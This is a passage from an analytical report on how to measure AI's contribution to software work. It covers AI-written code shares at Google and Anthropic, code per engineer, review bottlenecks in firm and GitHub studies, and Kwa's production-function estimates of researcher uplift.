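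Google has used more than one measure. In 2024, its engineers calculated the share for their completion tool by dividing the characters programmers accepted from AI by the total of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. Pasted text didn't count. By this formula, the share was already about 50% in June 2024, four months before Pichai gave a figure of just over a quarter for all new code. So AI's share may have changed between 2024 and 2026, even though Google reported 50% in both years.

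A count of merged lines is stricter in one respect, because it includes only code that has passed review. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% counts merged lines. The company's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but Anthropic says their estimates include scripts and experimental code, much of which would never reach the product. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* has the larger number in its headline and the smaller one, for production code, in its text.

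Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because its system for tracing code to Claude has gaps, and because some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators, not people. For example, if Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, generators produced 10 and people wrote 10, Claude's share would be 80% of all lines but 89% of the lines written by Claude or a person.

The filing is less clear. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a single change or a set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code reaches the product without human edits. The rise from over 80% in May to over 90% in September may therefore be partly due to a change in the unit being counted.

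Human edits also make it unclear who counts as the author. Suppose an agent drafts a 200-line pull request, and an engineer deletes 30 lines, rewrites another 50, and merges the resulting 170.

| Method of counting | AI-written share |
|---|---|
| Merged lines that are still the agent's | 120 of 170, or 71% |
| Lines accepted from AI, against lines typed by hand | 200 of 250, or 80% |
| Pull requests that an agent drafted | 1 of 1, or 100% |

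None of these methods is wrong, but a company that wants to look advanced can choose the last one. They also leave out the engineer's work in deciding what the agent should build.

The share of AI-written code also depends on which code base is counted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts it at roughly 90% for the team that builds Claude Code. That team works on a fairly new product with a tool it designed itself, so its figure is a poor guide to what a bank with thirty-year-old systems could expect.

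### Why a share fixes no speedup

Even a perfectly measured share wouldn't show how much time AI saves. Suppose an engineer spends 20% of an eight-hour day typing code, or 96 minutes, and AI takes over 80% of the typing. If the AI's lines would have taken as long to type as the rest, this saves about 77 minutes:

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16% of the day

The same work now takes 84% of the time it took before, a speedup of 1.19x. That is the most the engineer can gain from typing less, and it assumes that instructing the AI and checking its code take no time. If they take 77 minutes, the saving disappears. If they take 100, the day's work takes about 5% longer than before, even though AI still writes 80% of the code.

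The maximum time saved is higher for people who spend more of the day typing, and it also depends on which lines AI writes. If AI writes the repetitive 80% of lines, which used to take only half the typing time, the first engineer saves at most 10% of the day.

The share of code written by AI can also greatly understate the time saved, because some of the most useful help involves almost no code. For example, Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the running jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found a single debugging flag causing the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

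The working-day example also assumes that the amount of code stays the same. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day by hand and has agents add another 400, the AI-written share is 80%, but the engineer types as much as before. Something like this may be happening on GitHub. EconoTimes reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Combined with the shares of 17% and just over 40%, this implies that the other pull requests also increased, from around 90 million to perhaps 160 million. This calculation is rough because the inputs are rounded, but it shows no sign that people are starting less work themselves.

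### Code per person

An increase in the code each person produces looks more like a productivity gain than the share of code written by AI does. Anthropic has published two sets of figures, and the second is far higher than the first.

| Quarter | Code per person | Compared with | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5x | 2021 to 2024 | Merged lines per active contributor |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8x | 2021 to 2024 | Merged lines per active contributor |
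| April to June 2026 | 8x | 2021 to 2024 | Merged lines per active contributor |
| July to September 2026 | over 45x | 2024 | Code "contributed" per engineer |

Kwa gives the first three multiples, which come from Anthropic's chart of code per person. The last comes from the share-sale filing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and compares the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 with the daily average for 2024.

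The choice of baseline matters little compared with the other uncertainties. *When AI builds itself* gives the baseline for its 8x figure as 2021 to 2025 near the start, but as 2024 later. Anthropic found that daily lines per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so 2024 alone and the four-year average give about the same result. Output was already climbing in 2025, so including that year raises the baseline. If engineers merged 1.6 times as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, the five-year average would be 1.12 times the 2024 level, and output at 8x the 2024 level would be about 7.1x that average.

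The number of people in the denominator could matter more. Kwa notes that in Anthropic's chart an active contributor is anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start making occasional small changes with Claude's help, they count as contributors and pull the average down. If people who rarely code drop out of the count, the average rises without anyone writing more. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to explain much of the 8x. The filing refers to "engineers" instead, which may be a smaller group.

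The jump from 8x to 45x is hard to explain as a continuation of the same series. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, code per person grew about 1.8-fold a quarter. At that rate it would have reached about 14x in the third quarter. Growth had also been slowing, as code per person more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but rose by only about 40% in the second. Reaching 45x would have required more than fivefold growth in three months. Better models and large teams of agents may account for some of this. Anthropic may also have counted code that it previously left out, such as experiments, or a few huge projects may have raised the average. Outsiders can't tell without a definition of "contributed", so it is safer not to treat all four figures as a single trend.

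Multiplying each increase in volume by the matching share of code that Claude didn't write gives a rough check on both figures. If volume rose to eight times its old level and Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, each person would still be merging 1.6 times as many lines from other sources as in 2024. At 45 times the volume and exactly 90%, each person would be merging 4.5 times as many. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are surely not typing four times as much as before, so either automatic generators now produce far more code or Claude's true share is well above 90%. That share would have to be about 98% for the number of lines from other sources to match its 2024 level.

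A company has good reason to be careful with numbers in a securities filing, because investors can sue over misleading ones. But Montoro notes that Anthropic warns in the same filing that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating metrics, and that the 90% figure comes from its internal records.

### Longer code for the same job

More lines don't necessarily mean more software. To do the same job, one programmer might call a function that already exists in the project, while another copies its contents, adds checks for errors that can't occur and explains each step in a comment. Programmers call the second version verbose. It inflates line counts and gives the next person more to read.

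In the 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per pull request when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by these numbers gives a range of 3.1x to 6.6x. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy", and gets 4.4x.

The trial is a weak basis for this correction. It was small, its models are now old, and some of the extra lines may have been useful, for example as more thorough tests. Anthropic's engineers in 2026 could have written tidier or more bloated code than the people in the trial.

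Kwa also gives a reason to doubt that verbosity explains most of the increase. Once AI writes most of the code, switching from human to AI style can't inflate the count much further. When Anthropic's output per person reached 2.5x in late 2025, AI was already writing most of it. Output then more than tripled in two quarters, and Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. If so, most of that later growth is extra functionality, though some of it may be worth little, like dashboards that people build only because AI makes them easy to build. He accepts that the argument could fail, because engineers who no longer have time to read the code won't notice it becoming bloated.

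Other counts have grown even faster. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. But an agent can make a commit after every small step, so this increase isn't good evidence that the world is producing fourteen times as much useful software.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, but notes that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. Such a reward would give staff an obvious reason to have Claude write more code than necessary. Even without one, counts can still be inflated, since people can produce unnecessary code just because it is easy or fun.

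### Whether the code is any good

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. The company has much better evidence for the first than for the second.

Over the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's staff corrected Claude, redirected it or took over from it less and less often. The company also had a Claude model judge whether sessions succeeded, meaning the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

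Such a large rise probably reflects a real improvement, but there is reason for some caution about the exact figure of 76%. One Claude model was grading another's work, and a session can look successful even if someone finds a bug a week later. In METR's transcript study, the AI judge tended to count a session as a success when the user just left. Anthropic's staff may also have learned which problems to give Claude, and the company acknowledges that changes in workload can shift the rates in the short term.

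For the second test, Anthropic relies on staff opinion. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agree. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better than human code within the year. The company published no comparison in which engineers rated code without knowing who wrote it, though that would be a fairly simple check.

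Anthropic also tested Claude as a reviewer. It found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so this is useful evidence that Claude can find mistakes, but it doesn't show how many Claude makes. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

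The Claude Code team has gone furthest in relying on such tools. According to InfoQ, the team believes nobody needs to keep all of its code in mind. The team described one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and said it still lacks one of the controls it wants. Fifty rounds might mean that the process is very thorough or that the first draft was very bad, but either way the pull request adds only one to a count of merged pull requests.

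There is little independent evidence, and most of it concerns other companies or older tools. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent code back more often once firms used coding agents. This suggests that the submitted code was worse, although reviewers may also be stricter with code they know came from AI. The agents in METR's early tests often left out tests and documentation. Neither result shows how Claude's code at Anthropic compares with code written by the company's engineers.

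Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They recommend that AI companies go back over past work to find out, but rank this among the most laborious measurements they propose.

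## Whether individual gains reach the firm's output

A faster programmer helps a company only if it ends up with more or better finished software. Pass-through is the part of an individual's gain that shows up in what the team or firm delivers. In 2026, two groups of economists tried to measure pass-through on a large scale, one by following companies and the other by following developers on GitHub. Both found a large increase in code but only a small increase in finished software.

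### Experiments before agents

Earlier experiments measured how quickly developers finished a coding task and did not follow the code into a product. In the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues, the tool cut the time spent on an artificial exercise by 56%. At Google, Paradis and colleagues found a saving of about 21% on a set task that was closer to the company's own work.

Field trials came closer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a code-completion tool to randomly chosen developers. Those developers completed an estimated 26% more tasks, measured as pull requests, which is the increase Newman mentioned. The estimate covers 4,867 developers and has a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

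Random assignment shows that the tool caused the difference in pull request counts, but not that developers got more work done, since those with the tool may have split the same work into more pull requests. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting something closer to the finished product, such as features that reach customers.

### What happened at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton could follow the work that far because their data came from Jellyfish, which makes software that managers use to track their engineers' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, such as commits, meetings and closed tasks, from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

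Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all, because nobody assigned AI to these firms at random. Suppose pull requests rise by 30% at one firm after it adopts agents, and by 10% over the same months at a firm that hasn't adopted them yet. Chen and Stratton would attribute the other 20 percentage points to the agents. This works only if pull requests would otherwise have grown at the same rate at both firms. They think this assumption is reasonable, because a firm's adoption date depends heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take. But firms that approve new tools quickly may also be improving faster for other reasons.

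| Change after adoption | Completion and chat tools | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved issues | slight rise, not significant | slight rise, not significant |

The last row counts issues that firms resolved in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Firms mark an issue resolved once its code is running in their product. Chen and Stratton also counted epics, which are whole features or projects, and again found only a slight rise.

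For agents, their estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. Agents may still have produced a worthwhile gain, but even a 12% increase would be only about half as large as the increase in pull requests.

If agents let firms take on bigger issues, a simple count of issues would miss some of the gain. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had grown. Firms could also have used the gain to do the same work with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineering employment, so the study could have missed a modest cut in engineering staff.

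All these figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the new tools, so they understate what agents do for heavy users. Averaging can't easily explain the gap between the increases in code and finished work, though, because it should dilute both.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with data up to August. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that, in the revised version, lines of code rise by 44% after firms adopt agents, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. Chen and Stratton call the last result borderline. The 13.7% estimate is above the top of the range in the August version. Newer agents probably explain part of the increase, but the sample also changed, to 655 firms. Resolved issues, the measure of finished work, still grew only about 40% as much as pull requests.

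### Where the code gets stuck

The August data suggest that code review is the main obstacle. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, reports that after firms adopted agents, the average review took 49% longer and included 35% more comments. Reviewers asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%.

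These numbers could account for most of the missing output. Of every 100 pull requests a typical firm used to open, 87 passed without a request for changes. The firm now opens 123, of which about 92 pass, so the number that pass the first time has grown by only 6%. Those that need changes can still be merged. In a sample of 567 pull requests developers made with Claude Code, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects eventually merged 84%, although 45% of those needed changes first. But each correction takes more of an engineer's and a reviewer's time.

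The rise in comments is weaker evidence that reviewers are working harder, because AI now writes some of them. Pipeline Mag puts AI's share of review comments at 23.3%. After the 35% increase, there are 135 comments for every 100 before agents. If AI writes 23.3% of those, or about 31, people would be writing about 104, only slightly more than before. AI comments are a less likely explanation for the longer reviews.

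In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both how fast engineers write code and how good the code is. A made-up team with 100 working hours a week shows how this creates a bottleneck. Before AI, each change takes eight hours to write and two to review, so the team finishes ten a week and spends 20 hours on review. If AI halves the writing time, the number of changes the team finishes depends on whether it can spend more time on review and whether the new code takes longer to check.

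| | Hours to write | Hours to review | Weekly hours of review | Changes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Same quality, review time fixed | 4 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Same quality, review time can grow | 4 | 2 | 33 | 16.7 |
| Worse code, review time can grow | 4 | 3 | 43 | 14.3 |
| Worse code, review time fixed | 4 | 3 | 20 | 6.7 |

If the only problem is the amount of code, the team can solve it by moving people from writing to reviewing. If the code is also worse, moving people helps but doesn't recover the full gain. In the last row, the team would do better to stop using AI.

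Firms seem to move people from coding to review. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. But firms can't assign just anyone to review. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms picked reviewers at random. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague got to them about once a week.

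In the November version, pull requests wait about 60% longer for a reviewer, which suggests that reviewers are short of time. Reviews also take about 58% longer once they start, which is some evidence that the code is worse. Pull requests hadn't grown noticeably in the August data, so reviews probably aren't taking longer just because each one covers more code.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. The junior engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after some of it caused outages. Such a rule would slow reviews even if most of the code were as good as before. Woodruff thinks review is working as a safeguard, because the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. But he points out that this count doesn't show how many serious failures reached customers.

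### From a line of code to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed individual developers and counted their output at six stages, from lines of code to published releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, based on this research, reported in September 2026 that developers with AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software.

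The paper's May version uses public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active before the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because some apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed, relying mainly on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

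| Stage | Completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Supervised agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. Each column shows the additional effect of one kind of tool, and these effects add up to MIT Sloan's totals. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted an eightfold increase in code with a 30% increase in releases, but in this version the eightfold increase comes from supervised agents alone, which raised releases by 20%. The 30% also includes the gain from completion tools.

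The 20% is an average of very different results. Developers who adopted Claude Code released 29% more, while the estimates for Copilot's supervised agent and for Codex are close to zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the differences come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test this, the economists applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI program for packaging software. New Docker users made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for users of supervised agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase in coding.

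The percentages are less useful for predicting a firm's gain because they give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Professional engineers are probably more like the most active group. This may be one reason Chen and Stratton found a much smaller rise in commits. Another may be that many people in the firms they studied didn't use the tools.

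A different weakness of counting releases is that many projects publish new versions on a schedule. A monthly release could contain twice as many improvements without changing the count, so the real gain in finished software could be larger than 20%. This is less of a concern for Chen and Stratton's results because they checked the size of issues, but Demirer and colleagues have no similar check on what each release contains.

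### A model of the shrinking gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a chain of stages. At each one, somebody has to turn the output of the previous stage into something larger, for example by combining commits into a pull request. If AI raises output at one stage by a factor *G*, and people put in the same effort at the next, output at the next stage rises by:

(0.75 × *G*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

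The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in incoming work raises a stage's output by about 0.75%. The exponent of −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The economists chose both values to fit the results for completion tools, which directly help only with writing code.

Completion raised lines of code by 228%, so *G* starts at 3.28. The formula turns this into 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for repositories and 1.09 for releases. The predicted gains of 13% for repositories and 9% for releases are close to the measured gains of 14% and 10%. Even if *G* were infinite at the first stage, releases would rise by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, the agents must also be helping with later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from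 the files, commits and pull requests, all of which rose more than the model predicts.

The close fit isn't strong evidence for the model, because two of its values were chosen to match five results. The model also assumes that people don't shift their effort towards later stages, but Chen and Stratton find that firms do. The gains could also shrink without bottlenecks, because if AI makes code easier to write, people may write more small tools and experiments that they never intend to release.

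Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores for the surge in new software that Judge had failed to find in 2025. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google Play recovered from about 42,000 new apps a month in January 2025 to around 60,000 by mid-2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

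However, total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell on Apple's store, Google Play and the Chrome browser's store. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The economists conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users, either because they are of poor quality or because users have limited time to discover them.

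This conclusion may be slightly too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. App store counts also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where a tool with five users may be very valuable.

Pipeline Mag reports different figures from what appears to be a newer version of the study, with more than 500,000 developers: 240% more commits from autonomous agents, 80% more projects and 30% more releases. If it is newer, the estimates for coding have risen while the estimate for releases has stayed the same.

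### Vendors' data and DORA's surveys

Companies that sell measurement tools report a similar pattern. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes an analysis by one of them, Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. In teams that used AI heavily, developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose 91%. Faros AI sells software that finds such bottlenecks, so it benefits if customers believe they have one. The teams also chose how much AI to use, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the differences.

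Estimates of the delay vary widely. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took 49% longer, while Michels and colleagues cite data from teams in which review time rose by 441%. Part of the difference may come from how people define review time. If an engineer submits a pull request on Friday evening and a colleague approves it on Monday morning, the review could count as 60 hours of elapsed time or ten minutes of work.

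DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how their teams work. In its 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower delivery of software and more failures after release. In 2025, it was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. Teams may be learning to deliver more software with AI, or the tools may have improved. But DORA relies on what people say about their own teams, and it compares teams that may differ in ways other than their use of AI.

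Michels and colleagues suggest that the age of the code matters more than review. They propose that AI brings real gains on new code, but these shrink or reverse on mature projects. Most firms have a lot of old code, so this could also explain why firms gain less than individuals do in experiments. This explanation remains a conjecture because none of the studies they reviewed set out to test it.

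### Whether the gap will close

Firms may need time to reorganise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers with data from 2017 and 2021, and found that firms using industrial AI did worse in the short run before doing better. Unfinished goods piled up in their factories, as pull requests now pile up awaiting review. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. This is evidence that poor early results can be temporary, but a factory that installs robots faces different problems from a software firm that buys a subscription.

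Some of the software data fit this explanation. The effect of supervised agents on releases grew gradually after adoption, as we would expect if finished products appear some time after the code. Chen and Stratton's estimate for resolved issues also looks more favourable with data that run to August 2026. Firms have also shifted labour towards review.

But better tools could produce the same improvement without any reorganisation. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their extra commits stayed fairly steady through two versions of the underlying model, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's completion tool, whose model stayed the same over the period, had no such rise. So better models probably mattered more than practice, at least for commits. Neither study separates the effects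 of better models and practice on finished software.

AI could remove the bottleneck more directly by taking over more of the reviewing. Nearly 80% of Chen and Stratton's firms had tried AI review tools by March 2026, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. People therefore still did most of the reviewing, so the data can't show what would happen if AI did it.

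Evidence on AI code reviewers comes mostly from vendors. In Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, 18% of AI reviews seemed to lead to a change in the code, and people replied to 56%. A low share could mean the comments weren't useful, or that most of the code was fine.

Jellyfish is more enthusiastic about its own use of an AI reviewer. Its developers more than doubled the number of pull requests they completed, and reviewers asked for 39% fewer changes. But their pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of colleagues who didn't use the tool. If the two groups' pull requests had been the same size before, twice as many at 18% of the size would contain only 36% as much code. The doubling therefore isn't evidence of twice as much software, though it may still be an improvement because small pull requests are easier to review.

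Chen and Stratton's projections depend heavily on how fast code review improves. According to Woodruff, their model projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace, but rise by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by making review only look faster, for example by approving more changes automatically. The average time to approval would fall whether or not review had really sped up, and a company might not discover for months that nobody had understood the code.

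## What more code implies about research output

AI laboratories write most of their code for research, so neither lines of code nor software releases measure the output they care about. In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person to estimate how much research the extra code represents. He argued that researcher uplift at the company was probably above 2x. Researcher uplift is the factor by which people would have to work faster at everything to match the effect of AI.

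He assumes that researchers wouldn't spend time on so much code if it were of little use. To estimate how useful the code is, he needs a rule for how code and other work combine to produce research.

### From 8x the code to a 2.83x gain

Economists call such a rule a production function. It takes the quantity of each input and returns the total value of what people produce. Kwa uses two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He starts with the most common form, called Cobb-Douglas:

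*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

*Y* is the value of the research, *C* is the amount of code and *N* is the amount of other work. β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable.

Suppose the amount of code rises by a factor *M* while the amount of other work stays the same. The research is now worth (*M* × *C*)^β × *N*^(1−β). Dividing this by the old value cancels everything except *M*, which leaves the researcher uplift, *U*:

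*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

Under this rule, researchers do best to keep dividing their time as before, however fast coding becomes, so the amount of other work stays the same. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.22x.

The uplift *U* depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. It is 1.87x if β is 30%, but only 1.52x if β is 20%. *U* exceeds 2x only if β is more than a third, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa says he is very unsure about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The review of software developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found shares from 9% to 61%, so a share below a third is quite possible, though the share depends heavily on whether debugging counts as coding.

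### Why substitution hardly changes the answer

Cobb-Douglas makes a particular assumption about how well code can replace other work. Kwa relaxes it with a more general rule, which has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Y* = [β × *C*^ρ + (1 − β) × *N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is close to zero, more code adds little without more of the other work, just as extra left shoes are little use without right ones. When σ is high, either input can readily replace the other. A value of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas again.

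If AI multiplies the code a researcher writes per hour by *g*, and researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, then:

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ−1)

Outsiders don't know *g*, but they can choose a value of σ and find the *g* that produces eight times as much code. That also gives the researcher uplift. Kwa's results for β = 0.5 include these:

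| σ | Code per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

At σ = 0.5, other work is a serious bottleneck. Coding is 23 times as fast, but researchers don't need 23 times as much code, so they cut their coding time from 50% of the day to 17%. They still write eight times as much code, and they use the time they save to do about 1.7 times as much other work.

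At σ = 3, coding is only 4.2 times as fast, but code replaces other work so well that researchers spend nearly all their time on it. They write eight times as much code and do about a tenth as much of everything else. The uplift is almost the same as when coding speeds up enormously but researchers can't make full use of it.

With σ = 0, an eightfold increase is impossible. Even if code took no time, researchers could only double their other work, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times as fast as before and that people there still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. But someone who is confident that other work is a strict bottleneck could instead conclude from the same model that researchers are writing code their research doesn't need.

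It is partly luck that σ matters so little here. When σ is close to 1, changing it shifts the logarithm of *U* by about:

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* is about 7.4. At that point two effects cancel. Easier substitution lets researchers gain more from a given coding speedup, but it also means a given increase in code implies a smaller speedup. At *M* = 8 the term is only 0.08.

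The effects cancel only near 7.4. Anthropic's later figure of 45x would therefore give a much less precise estimate than the 8x, even if the two were comparable. The estimate would be 3.7x at σ = 0.5, 6.7x at σ = 1 and 12.2x at σ = 2.

### If AI helps less with important code

So far the model treats all code alike. Kwa thinks that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and that low-stakes code is usually worth less per line. He therefore separates the two and assumes they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. He also assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

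Suppose researchers used to split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For total lines to rise eightfold, AI must make low-stakes code about 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code about 2.8 times as fast. Researchers then produce about twelve times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. In this model, the combined output is worth 6.2 times as much as before, and the researcher uplift is the square root of that, or 2.49x.

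Kwa's estimate is 2.66x if low-stakes code used to take 30% of coding time and 2.33x if it took 90%. He considers shares outside this range implausible. A lower share would require AI to speed up low-stakes code more than 45-fold, and a higher share would mean researchers at a leading laboratory had spent less than 10% of their coding time on anything important.

However, these estimates move in the wrong direction. If nearly all code is low-stakes, AI speeds up nearly all of it equally, so the uplift should return to 2.83x, but it falls instead. This happens because Kwa's formula for dividing time weights the two kinds of code differently from his formula for valuing code. With the same weights in both, the uplift is about 2.4x when low-stakes code took 30% of coding time and about 2.8x when it took 90%. Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. The error doesn't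 undermine his conclusion, because every figure is still above 2x.

### Where the argument could fail

The more serious doubts are about the figure of 8. Kwa's rough correction for verbose code divides it by 1.83, which gives 4.4. With that lower figure, his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x, so this correction alone puts the claim of "more than 2x" in doubt.

The simpler formula, *M*^β, shows how quickly the uplift falls when coding also took a smaller share of the time:

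| Growth in useful code | Coding took 20% of time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 1.52x | 1.87x | 2.83x |
| 4.4x | 1.34x | 1.56x | 2.09x |
| 2.5x | 1.20x | 1.32x | 1.58x |

The last row reflects an objection from Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR. Rush agreed that AI could plausibly have doubled what a researcher gets done, but thought Kwa was relying too heavily on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the 8x growth in code shrinks to less than 2.7x (8 ÷ (1.5 × 2)). Rush puts the growth in real code closer to 2.5x, and he thinks the argument "falls apart" at that level. Even if researchers spend half their time coding, 2.5x gives an uplift of 1.58x, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x.

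Rush's correction may be too large. The formula already assumes that extra code is worth less and less, which is why eight times as much code raises research output by only 2.83x. Removing the least valuable half of the code before applying the formula could discount the same code twice.

Kwa also argues that code people choose to write can't be worthless. Suppose someone spends an hour with AI on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand. If they are choosing sensibly, the tool is worth at least as much as an hour of their other work, which is a twenty-fifth of the value of 25 hours of hand-written code. Kwa thinks low-value code could bring the uplift below 2x only if AI made people more than 20 times as fast at writing it and it was worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

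That may be less far-fetched than it sounds, because people can switch to the tasks AI does quickest without the totals showing it. In its May note, METR raised this problem with Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They had combined a fivefold speedup on the requests they studied with the 11% of work for which people regularly used Claude. METR objected that a fivefold speedup on "translate this paragraph" needn't apply to everything a translator used to do. If people switch to the quick tasks within each category, even a huge measured speedup could produce only a tiny gain in value. Kwa treats code as one or two categories, so his model can miss the same kind of switching.

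Kwa's reasoning also fails if researchers spend their time badly, for example because company policy encourages them to write code. He attributes the misjudgements in METR's 2025 trial partly to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff don't share. But he expects badly spent time to distort the figures more as AI improves, whereas verbosity should inflate the count by a more constant factor.

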